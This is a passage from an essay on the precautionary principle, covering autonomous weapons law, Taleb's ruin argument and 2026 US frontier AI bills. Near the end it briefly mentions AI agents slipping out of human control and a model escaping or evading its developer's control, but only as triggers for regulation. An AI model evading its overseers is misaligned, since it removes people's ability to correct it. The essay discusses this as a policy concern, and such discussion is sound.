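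His first priority for relations between states is constant communication, and he cites the Cold War hotline between the White House and the Kremlin as a precedent. He admits that more dialogue sounds "clichéd", but he thinks it builds trust and gives governments a chance to back down in a crisis. He also points to a summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023, where more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for safeguards and human oversight. The drafters won that support by leaving each government wide discretion.

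Meanwhile, he wants the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities. Several military powers have rejected a ban, and a country that held back alone would exchange one danger for another, which he calls risk substitution. He quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which concluded in 2021 that defending against AI-equipped adversaries without AI is "an invitation to disaster".

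Soft law could reduce some of the risks that precautionary regulation is meant to address. A shared standard for testing weapons in unfamiliar surroundings might prevent accidents, and governments could adopt it without waiting for a treaty. Soft law is less useful when the danger comes from speed. A hotline helps leaders who have time to talk, but two drone swarms could do great damage before anyone called, even if the call then prevented a second exchange.

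Pressure to keep pace with rivals also makes voluntary standards harder to follow, because an army afraid of falling behind has a reason to skip tests. The drafters in The Hague recognised that slow adoption could put a country at a military disadvantage and that premature adoption could cause accidental harm. They left each government to weigh the two risks.

### Must every criterion hold?

Thierer has been inconsistent about whether a harm needs all the features on his list. In 2016 he wrote of "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" harm and of scenarios that "meet those criteria", as if all were necessary. In 2022 and 2023 he joined the features with "or", as if one were enough.

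| Criterion | Accidental war between autonomous weapons | Wrongful arrests through facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | Unknown | Yes, if police scan enough faces |
| Tangible | Yes | Yes |
| Immediate | Unclear | Yes |
| Irreversible | Yes | Partly, since courts can free and compensate people |
| Catastrophic | Yes, if it escalates | No |

If all five conditions must hold, killer robots don't qualify for precaution, since nobody can show that a catastrophe is highly probable. Thierer claimed only three of the conditions for them. But if one condition is enough, precaution would also cover ladders and kitchen knives, which threaten life and limb, and few technologies would be left to permissionless innovation.

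Thierer could reply that he meant each feature on the list to strengthen the case for precaution, not to serve as an item on a checklist. In 2023 he wrote that precautionary restraints are "most justifiable" when harms have these features, which suggests this reading. It fits his exceptions better, but it doesn't tell a regulator how much each feature counts. Two officials could both cite Thierer and reach opposite decisions, one restricting a technology because its harm would be irreversible and the other permitting it because the harm is improbable.

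His case for trial and error suggests that irreversibility and catastrophe should matter most, because people can learn from an error only if they survive it and can correct it. Tangible and immediate harms are the easiest to learn from, because everyone can see what went wrong, so by his own reasoning tangibility and immediacy are poor grounds for an exception.

### Why demand high probability?

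High probability is the hardest criterion to defend. The Rio Declaration deals with threats that science has not yet confirmed. If a harm is highly probable, ordinary safety regulation can address it and governments hardly need a precautionary principle. Sunstein's example of a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths would fail this criterion by a wide margin.

In Thierer's defence, without some threshold any frightening story could stop a technology. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* rejects his market-led approach but makes a related criticism, that a principle based on uncertainty gives little guidance about what to regulate. It proposes instead that governments prepare now by building expert institutions with flexible powers and access to information, so that they can act competently once a danger becomes clearer. This would cost companies very little, but action at that point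 would be too late for a weapon that had already spread.

A more generous reading is that Thierer means the probability of harm if nobody restricts the technology. In 2022 he called it "abundantly clear" that unrestricted use of killer robots would have catastrophic consequences. This reading fits bazookas. Any one bazooka will probably never kill anybody, but if shops sold them freely, some buyers would almost certainly use them to kill. Cheap autonomous drones in the hands of terrorists may be a similar case. The reading doesn't fit an accidental war between two armies' weapons, because its probability would be unknown even if both sides used the weapons freely. Asking critics to describe a credible chain of events would rule out implausible scenarios without requiring a probability estimate that nobody has.

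A test that requires tangible and immediate harm also favours the technology from the start. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of innovation tend to be "anticipated, concrete, immediate", while its harms usually are not. Thierer could answer that a distant harm leaves time to observe and adapt, which is true of many consumer products, but armies rarely give up a weapon once they have it.

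### The exception for facial recognition

Thierer also accepts that precaution may be needed for "pervasive automated policing efforts involving facial recognition". In 2022 he thought that some algorithmic profiling by law enforcement might already satisfy his test. Yet a wrongful arrest, though serious, is far from a catastrophe. In 2016 he had also found the case for "policy prudence" easier to make for human cloning and genetic experiments, because they raise moral questions about what it means to be human.

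The power of the state would explain Thierer's facial recognition exception better than his list does. A customer who dislikes a household robot can return it, and the manufacturer learns from the lost sale, but a pedestrian scanned by the police can't switch to another police force, so officials have less reason to correct their errors. Thierer does not spell this argument out, but it fits his rejection of Bostrom's surveillance proposals as a route to repression.

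The same reasoning applies to weapons, since the people underneath a military drone are not its customers either. An exception for coercive state power would therefore cover both of his main cases and leave out most civilian robots. It would also cover armed police robots and border drones, even if they could do little harm. But it would miss a civilian robot that could cause a catastrophe without government involvement.

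### Has the line moved since 2023?

In 2025 and 2026 Thierer was mostly arguing about general-purpose AI, and his default position had not changed. He warned a House subcommittee that European and state rules were burdening American developers. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his position as allowing experiments unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", and using targeted laws against specific abuses. That wording leaves out irreversibility and catastrophe, the two features that most justify his exception for weapons.

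In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. It would pause AI development indefinitely, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Thierer and Thielman called this authoritarian and warned of damage to economic growth, national security and free speech. The bill is a hard case for Thierer's criteria for precaution, because people who fear superintelligence also fear an irreversible catastrophe. By those criteria, the main difference between the two threats is that killer robots are more tangible than superintelligence. In 2023 Thierer described controlling superintelligence as a far more open-ended challenge than controlling drones, but that concerns how feasible regulation is, not how bad the harm would be.

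Other market-minded writers have mostly kept the same position. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) recommends regulating specific applications case by case. Londoño's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) calls for light-touch rules that address "core concerns". Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has shifted slightly. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, but supports its successor, SB 53. He still thinks governments should wait until a problem becomes clear before regulating it, because premature rules are hard to undo.

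The bigger change came from the Trump administration, which had favoured a light touch. The Civitas Institute reports that the White House considered reviewing AI models before their release, and that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that a process like the Food and Drug Administration's might be necessary. Such a process would amount to licensing. The Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) criticised the change as a retreat. Officials worried that highly capable AI tools could exploit weaknesses in critical computer systems. These tools are hard to place on either side of Thierer's line because they are commercial products that an attacker can use as weapons.

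## The case that existing law is enough, even for weapons

Thierer and the campaigners agree that autonomous weapons call for some precaution but disagree about how much. Several military lawyers and one prominent roboticist think a ban would be a mistake even for these weapons, because the law of war already forbids the attacks that campaigners fear and a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

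### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

The law of war outlaws a few weapons entirely and restricts how armies use the rest. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks with any weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A weapon that always fails this test has no lawful use, but most weapons fail it only in some places.

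Michael Schmitt, who then taught law at the US Naval War College, replied to Human Rights Watch in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) by distinguishing illegal weapons from illegal uses of weapons. He argued that a machine that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier is not illegal for that reason alone, because an army could use it in a desert or a stretch of ocean where there are no civilians. Sending it into a city would be a crime, but the fault would be in where the army chose to use it. Schmitt would rely on the existing rules about attacks, together with the Article 36 review of new weapons. The obvious objection comes from Human Rights Watch's history of cluster munitions, which armies also defended with desert examples and then used in towns.

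Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, compared two existing weapons. An anti-personnel mine explodes under whoever steps on it, and the Phalanx gun on American warships fires by itself at incoming missiles. Neither can tell an enemy from a civilian. Many states have renounced the mine, yet hardly anyone objects to the Phalanx. Corn attributes the difference to the setting, since something flying fast and low towards a warship is almost certainly a missile. But the mine is an awkward example for the view that law should regulate only how weapons are used. The United States preferred to let each army decide where a minefield was safe, but most states chose to ban the whole category.

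### The soldier as the standard

Corn also points out that soldiers are themselves autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can guarantee. Training can't eliminate the chance that a soldier will break the law, but nobody thinks this makes soldiers illegal. Armies rely on training and responsible command to make it likely that soldiers will obey the law. He would let armies field machines only once it is possible to validate that a machine's compliance with the law merits at least as much confidence as a human soldier's.

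Corn uses this standard to argue against a ban, but it is demanding. An army cannot field the weapon until it produces evidence that the weapon meets the standard. This is the Wingspread Statement's reversed burden of proof, applied through a licence, much as regulators treat a new drug. Corn and the campaigners therefore disagree over whether any machine should have the chance to meet the standard.

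### Arkin's argument that machines could spare civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expects some machines will eventually meet the requirements of existing law. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure a target is hostile, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. It also would not act out of anger or revenge. People under stress tend to ignore evidence that contradicts their expectations, which Arkin thought had contributed to an American warship's attack on an Iranian airliner in 1988. He added that a robot working alongside soldiers might report their crimes.

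Arkin took his evidence about human conduct from a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. About 10 percent of the soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property without need. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. Arkin thought robots only had to behave better than these troops, and he did not expect them to be perfect.

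His design for such a robot includes an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack before the weapon can fire, using constraints that programmers have written from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It blocks any attack that breaks a constraint or that no order calls for. Otherwise it searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians while still completing the mission.

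The governor can only assess a target using data from its sensors and databases. If that data labels a school as a barracks, the governor will approve an attack on the school. People make this mistake too. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Fear and anger don't seem to explain that strike, and an emotionless machine using the same list would have had no grounds to reject the target.

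If Arkin is right about the other errors, a permanent ban would lead to civilian deaths that better machines would have prevented. In 2013, however, he supported a moratorium until the technology could meet legal standards, which is itself a precautionary measure.

### What evidence would settle it

Arkin's prediction could in principle be tested by comparing civilian deaths and injuries from autonomous weapons, soldiers on the ground, and remotely piloted drones. The comparison with drones is the harder test for his prediction. A robot's greatest advantage over a soldier is that it can wait without risking a soldier's life, but it largely loses that advantage over a drone, whose pilot is thousands of miles away and also in no danger.

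The missions would also have to be similar. Armies give machines the easy cases first, and a gun that shoots at missiles over open water will have an excellent record even if it would do badly in a market. Researchers would need to compare weapons used in similar places, against enemies trying to deceive them. They would need to count the harm per military objective achieved as well as per attack, because a weapon can avoid doing harm by not firing. They would also need investigators on the ground, because aerial cameras can miss people inside buildings.

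Showing that a machine wrongly attacks civilians less often than soldiers do would take a great many test cases. Suppose that soldiers do so in one engagement out of every 1,000 (the figure is invented). A machine with the same error rate would have a 0.999 to the power *n* chance of getting through *n* independent engagements without a wrongful attack. This falls below 5 percent only when *n* reaches about 3,000. An army could run that many simulations in an afternoon, but it would have to show that they resembled a war, and it might have to repeat the tests after a major software update.

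A weapon that causes less civilian harm per attack can still increase total civilian harm if it leads to more attacks. If a new weapon halves the average harm per attack but is so cheap and safe for its owner that commanders order three times as many attacks, total harm rises by half.

No government appears to have published a comparison of this kind. The closest evidence concerns remotely piloted drones. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, studied classified data on American air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft, although officials had often presented drones as the more precise weapon. One explanation was that pilots of crewed aircraft had more training in avoiding civilian harm. His finding shows that casualties need to be counted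 even when engineers have good reasons to expect precision, though it does not show that autonomous weapons would do worse than people.

The public may not get better evidence soon. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies its review to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A Senate committee proposed in June 2026 that the Pentagon keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For now, Arkin's argument supports continued research on these weapons but only weakly supports using them near civilians.

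### Why a ban might fail

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, made the best-known case against a treaty in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They expected autonomy to arrive gradually. An army automates the steering of an aircraft, then its defences, then the search for targets, each time because combat has become too fast for the crew. No one ever decides to build a killer robot, so a ban would have to draw a line somewhere in a series of small, useful improvements. States would disagree about where to draw it, and those most likely to cheat would gain from everyone else's restraint.

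Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States and its allies to develop standards step by step instead, by reviewing their own weapons, explaining publicly how they do so, and letting good practice become accepted rules. Corn was also doubtful about a ban, because he thought it unrealistic to expect states to give up a weapon if its developers can show that it distinguishes lawful targets with little error.

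Gradual change is also a problem for review, though, because an army that compares each upgrade only with the previous version may end up with a weapon it would never have approved in one step. Standards that grow out of practice also tend to come late, after armies have bought the weapons and come to depend on them. The argument is more persuasive against the total ban that campaigners wanted in 2013 than against their later proposal to prohibit weapons that target people, since drafters can describe a target more easily than a degree of autonomy.

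### Who answers for an unlawful attack

These lawyers think that campaigners exaggerate the accountability gap. Schmitt argued that a human can be responsible for an engagement even when no human takes part in it. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is guilty of them, and so is a commander who knowingly sends a weapon where it cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Anderson and Waxman added that states are responsible for what their forces do even when no court can convict an individual. They worried that insisting on an individual culprit for every death could block machines that would reduce deaths.

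In Schmitt's examples somebody made a culpable choice, so they do not cover the campaigners' hard case, the attack on a wedding party that nobody intended or foresaw. Corn's comparison with soldiers suggests where to look for responsibility in that case. Soldiers' respect for the law depends on their training and on commanders who enforce it. A machine's compliance depends mostly on the people who designed, tested and approved it, and the lieutenant who switches it on cannot inspect the software. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". Unless that chain includes the officials who approved the weapon, the lieutenant could have to answer for their mistake.

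Commanders also have little practical guidance. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, offers five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, because formal doctrine does not yet include them. Officers already have a legal duty to supervise, but they may not know how to supervise such software adequately.

### The American and Russian positions

The United States put much of this case to other governments in a 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The paper urged states not to stigmatise or ban the technology and gave examples of automation that could protect civilians, such as munitions that destroy themselves if they miss and software that helps commanders predict the effects of a strike. In 2023 the United States joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South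 Korea in proposing draft articles that would prohibit, among other weapons, those designed to attack civilians and those whose effects armies cannot limit, both of which existing law already forbids. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) repeats, without figures, the humanitarian claim that AI can make operations more precise, and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI.

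In a 2017 working paper, Russia acknowledged that states had banned some weapons in advance, but said those bans were a poor guide for autonomous weapons, which were a much broader and less well understood class. In 2019 it argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators and so hit fewer civilians by accident. In its contribution to a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General, it said it saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions or for changing the law of war. Russia accepts that people should control these weapons, but wants each state to decide how.

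Taken literally, Russia's 2017 argument reverses the precautionary principle, because it treats ignorance about a weapon as a reason not to regulate it. Both governments' position depends on how seriously each state tests its own weapons, which outsiders can rarely check.

### The rule in Directive 3000.09

The American government has at least published its rule. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 white paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that no single level of judgment fits every case.

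The rule does not require a human in the loop, though many people think it does. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and then let the weapon pick the individual targets. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected an American colonel who had said in 2021 that a human in the loop was required, and Corn described the policy in much the same way. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS in June 2026 also cited the directive as proof that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

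The main safeguard is a procedure in which three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from the operator. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review, which partly addresses the worry about small upgrades.

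There are several ways around the senior review:

- **Defensive weapons** do not need it if an operator supervises them and they protect bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects.
- **Semi-autonomous weapons** do not need it as long as they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes weapons that are capable of acting autonomously but that the military fields as semi-autonomous.
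- **Mines and cyber weapons** fall outside the directive altogether.
- **Urgent cases** can skip it, because the deputy secretary of defense may waive either review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reported. Under a law for the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon must report waivers of the directive to Congress and explain them, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

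It is not entirely clear whether the rule still stands in this form. Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January 2026 Pentagon memo had "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgement. But the Pentagon still cited the directive as its policy in June, and Liang treated the requirement as established later that summer. The 90 days that NSPM-11 allowed for an update ended on September 3, 2026. Tan described the update as still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 text is the latest public one.

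In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the danger to American troops, and warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still saw a chance for Congress to require human judgement by law. The Senate committee's draft would do that, and would also require ways for operators to intervene and fail-safes that restore manual control, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

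The decision matters more as the number of weapons grows. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported plans for a new command to bring together the military's drone programmes, with a first operational date of October 1, 2027. The directive is probably the best evidence that a state can regulate these weapons without a treaty. But a president can order it rewritten within 90 days, so it assures civilians and other countries less than a treaty would.

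### When every attack is lawful

The law of attacks has a gap because it is applied to one attack at a time. If two navies' autonomous weapons fired on each other's warships after a false alarm, every strike might be lawful, and the two countries could still be at war within hours. Even in a better Article 36 review, the reviewers would probably miss this danger, since they have only their own state's weapon to examine.

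Defenders of existing law can reply that this is an engineering problem. A navy could limit how many shots its weapons fire, how long they stay active and how far they travel, and require a person's approval before they return fire. The directive's rule about stopping or asking for input is already such a limit. A related bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require operators to keep a means of shutting down any deployed system that behaves in an unintended or illegal way. Such limits would reduce the size of an accident without taking away the guns that protect ships from missiles.

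In *Beyond Deadlock*, Zając (2022) proposes a longer list of restrictions. Zając, a philosopher, rejects a general ban on autonomous weapons but would forbid them to carry nuclear arms, because he argues that none of the arguments for autonomy apply there. He would also cap the power of their conventional arms. He would place renewable moratoriums of some years on attacks on people, the automation of higher command, very small weapons that are easy to smuggle, and learning during combat, which could introduce untested behaviour. The Senate committee's draft contains a version of his nuclear rule. It would prohibit using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets.

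This is a good argument against a total ban, but it no longer supports the claim that existing law is enough. The law of war does not require most of these limits, and they are useful only if governments adopt them before the accident they are meant to contain. Zając accepts this. He argues that nobody can know whether machines will ever be able to comply with the law in the harder cases, so a permanent ban might lose real benefits, but permitting them before somebody has demonstrated compliance is "not an option". He also admits that violations of a moratorium on learning in combat would be hard to detect. A navy can program its own weapons to stop after ten shots, but it cannot know whether the other side's weapons have the same limit.

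## The case for precaution wherever harm could spread without limit

Campaigners, Thierer and the military lawyers all treat autonomous weapons as a category and disagree about how strictly governments should regulate it. Other writers would instead base precaution on how far a harm could spread and whether anyone could recover from it. By that test, a landmine calls for less precaution than a laboratory virus not intended as a weapon.

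### Local harm and ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) presents the best-known version of this view. Its lead author, Nassim Taleb, is a former trader who writes about rare and extreme events. Like the Wingspread Statement, the paper's principle reverses the burden of proof. Under this principle, if people suspect that an action could severely harm public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it unless they are nearly certain it is safe.

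They apply this strict rule to very few cases. The harm must be systemic, meaning that it spreads through a whole connected system, and it must be able to end in ruin. Ruin is a loss from which the system cannot recover, as when a gambler loses his last chip or a species dies out. Everything else calls for ordinary risk management, in which officials estimate costs and benefits from past data and accept some losses.

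Taleb and colleagues answer Sunstein's charge that strong precaution is paralysing by pointing to this narrow scope. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the mistake doesn't make other people step into the road, and it may make them more careful. They write that "local failure serves as information for improvement. Global failure does not." Thierer says much the same about early planes and trains. He disagrees with them about the exceptions, because they don't require the harm to be probable or immediate.

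A regulator who doesn't know how likely a harm is can still study how the parts of a system are connected. Taleb and colleagues argue that analysts can often tell whether a system would spread a shock without knowing what the shock will be. They give the example of the 2008 financial crash. Banks depended on one another so heavily that trouble could cascade among them, even though data going back to the 1980s showed only calm.

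Connected systems tend to produce fat tails, where one event can outweigh all the others combined. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion, while human weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. If a harm has fat tails, a long safe record is weak evidence of safety, because the most harmful event may not have happened yet.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

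Taleb and colleagues also argue that small risks of ruin add up. Suppose that an activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin in any one year. The chance of surviving that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* independent years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of ruin at some point during those years is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance of ruin each year is 0.1 percent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. Over a thousand years it is about 63 percent. Each year's risk looks acceptable by itself, but the risks accumulate, which is why Taleb and colleagues would treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

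The formula applies equally to local harm. A city whose delivery robots had a 0.1 percent chance of killing someone each year would also face a 9.5 percent chance of a death over a century, but the city would survive and could change its rules.

The arithmetic also assumes that the yearly risk, *p*, never falls. If it started at 0.1 percent and halved every decade, the total risk would never exceed about 2 percent. The arithmetic is therefore an argument against living with a constant risk indefinitely. It doesn't show that a society must refuse every such risk from the start if it can reliably reduce the risk later.

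Taleb and colleagues go further and say that ruin lasts for ever, so its harm is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinite harm, outweighs every finite benefit. But banning a technology might also carry a tiny chance of ruin, for instance if the technology would have stopped a pandemic. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, and the calculation can't rank them. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. That answers fanciful worries, such as the idea that scratching one's nose could cause ruin, but a new technology has no such record.

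The argument is sounder when it does not rely on infinite harm. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter written for the British government's chief scientific adviser, Beckstead and Ord (2014) used similar arithmetic to infer the natural risk of human extinction from our survival so far. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, they would have had less than a 2 percent chance of lasting this long, so the natural risk is probably lower. Technology has no comparable track record. Nuclear weapons are less than a century old, and President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one out of three and even". Beckstead and Ord want a high degree of certainty that governments have taken all reasonable steps, but only against dangers with some baseline of scientific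 plausibility.

### Nuclear power and modified crops

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle to genetically modified crops but generally not to nuclear power. A reactor accident can do great damage, but the damage is far from global and scientists have studied radiation extensively, so governments can weigh the costs and benefits of each plant. Taleb and colleagues exempt nuclear power only in small quantities, and would invoke the principle if the world built enough reactors for some unseen risk to become systemic. They also worry about waste that remains toxic for hundreds of thousands of years.

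Modified crops reproduce and can crossbreed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. They also reach almost everyone, because processed foods contain corn as syrup, oil, starch and meal, and by 2014 almost 90 percent of corn grown in the United States was genetically modified. Traditional breeders changed plants slowly and in many places, so a harmful variety tended to die out where it arose. A company that puts an engineered variety into most of a country's fields skips that local testing.

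The psychologists Kenrick and Griskevicius called public fears of genetically modified crops irrational because the World Health Organization had never found ill effects. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food. Taleb and colleagues had already answered that a lack of observed harm doesn't rule out hidden risks, and that a systemic change needs a very long history before its safe record counts for much. But if the principle requires a very long history and also forbids people to begin one, no developer could ever meet the burden of proof, and the principle is in practice a ban.

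Other critics emphasise the harm that refusing genetically modified crops could do. Breeders engineered golden rice to supply a precursor of vitamin A, which many poor people lack. Taleb and colleagues reply that ordinary vitamin fortification can do the same job with less risk, and they compare using famine to argue for the crops to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Fortification is a fair answer where it reaches people. The comparison with roulette holds only if the crops could cause ruin, which is the point in dispute.

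The step from spread to ruin is the weakest part of their case. They explain well how an engineered gene might escape permanently, but not how it would end civilisation. To show the danger of planting a single variety, they cite the nineteenth-century potato famine, which killed about a million people in Ireland. The famine involved ordinary potatoes, so it counts against monoculture more than against genetic engineering. They also exempt antibiotics as long as their use stays local, although resistant bacteria cross borders. Many harms spread, and a regulator would still need some explanation of how one of them becomes ruinous.

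### When nobody is left to learn

Nick Bostrom made a narrower argument in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He wrote that people cannot deal with such risks by trial and error, because nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe afterward. In his view, they must anticipate the danger and act before such a catastrophe has ever happened, even if that is expensive.

Bostrom limited the claim to existential risks, so a disaster that killed millions but left civilisation able to rebuild would fall outside it. He offered his own rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, as a rule of thumb and distinguished it from maximin. He also doubted that anyone could halt a technology permanently, and preferred to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them.

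Bostrom's argument wouldn't apply if two navies' autonomous weapons started a war by accident, unless that war went nuclear. The survivors could learn from it, as people have learned from earlier wars. The case for precaution against such a war would have to rest on the number of deaths, which is a good reason but one that a government has to weigh against others.

People can also learn about an existential danger from smaller events. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 2001 Australian researchers who modified mousepox, a normally mild virus, accidentally produced a strain that killed 60 percent of mice, including mice immune to the original. Beckstead and Ord cite the experiment as a warning about what engineers might do to human diseases. Near misses and contained experiments help only if they resemble the feared disaster,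 and nobody can be sure in advance that they do.

### Does the test single out weapons?

Weapons differ in how their harm spreads. An autonomous gun that fires on the wrong truck does serious but local harm, which spreads only through something else, such as an enemy's automatic retaliation or a link to nuclear forces. A pathogen can spread on its own because it copies itself.

The mousepox researchers were not building a weapon, and knowledge that could make a virus deadlier can also help scientists make vaccines. Waiting for a weapon to appear may therefore mean acting too late. Guerra (2026) makes this case in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, after scientists used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an effective AI-enabled bioweapon.

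Most civilian robots come out on the permissive side, because the harm they do is local, although a large connected fleet might be different.

The word "weapon" still has advantages in drafting a law. Officials can usually establish what a machine is for, but deciding whether harm could spread without limit takes expert judgement, and the experts may exaggerate the danger. Taleb and colleagues admit that people often mistake local harm for ruin, and compare the overreaction to dangerous surgery on a benign growth. A test based only on spread also ignores some of the campaigners' concerns. A single machine that picks out people by their body heat threatens nobody outside its range, so the objection to it has to be based on dignity or accountability.

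The test is more useful for choosing remedies. Taleb and colleagues prefer to put barriers between the parts of a system, so that each part can fail without bringing down the rest. The ICRC and Zając propose limits on an autonomous weapon's area, duration or power, which would work this way.

### General-purpose AI and the bills of late 2026

General-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, is the hardest case for anyone who would apply precaution only to weapons. In a case study published with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge wrote that AI, like synthetic biology, is unlikely to stay within one nation. Developers can copy a model at almost no cost, so the same flaw may appear in many places at once.

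Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, accepts this reasoning. In 2025 he and several colleagues invoked the precautionary principle against the rush to build AI agents, which pursue goals on their own, because people might irreversibly lose control of them. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting in the world.

The EU's AI Act instead imposes its strictest rules on particular uses, such as social scoring or hiring, although it adds duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, objects that this approach assumes risks can be calculated, when some AI systems present deep uncertainty about both the probability and the size of the harm. Taleb sets aside ordinary risk management for a similar reason.

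Members of the US Congress have proposed three bills that would regulate the most advanced AI models whatever their use, but none has passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main precautionary power |
|---|---|---|
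| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence: developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal standards |

Representative Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This is a mild form of the reversed burden of proof. The draft would also cover models that companies use only internally, which makes sense if the fear is that a model could escape before anyone sells it. The limits on growth resemble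 Taleb's preference for changes slow enough that people can catch mistakes. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the measures would take 18 months to start, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

The AI company Anthropic has offered lawmakers a draft bill with a different trigger. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop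 a dangerous release. The draft is more cautious than Taleb about the scale of harm, since 50 casualties is nowhere near ruin, but it is much less cautious about evidence, because a regulator who has to wait until a danger is imminent may have no time left to act.

### Resilience as the alternative

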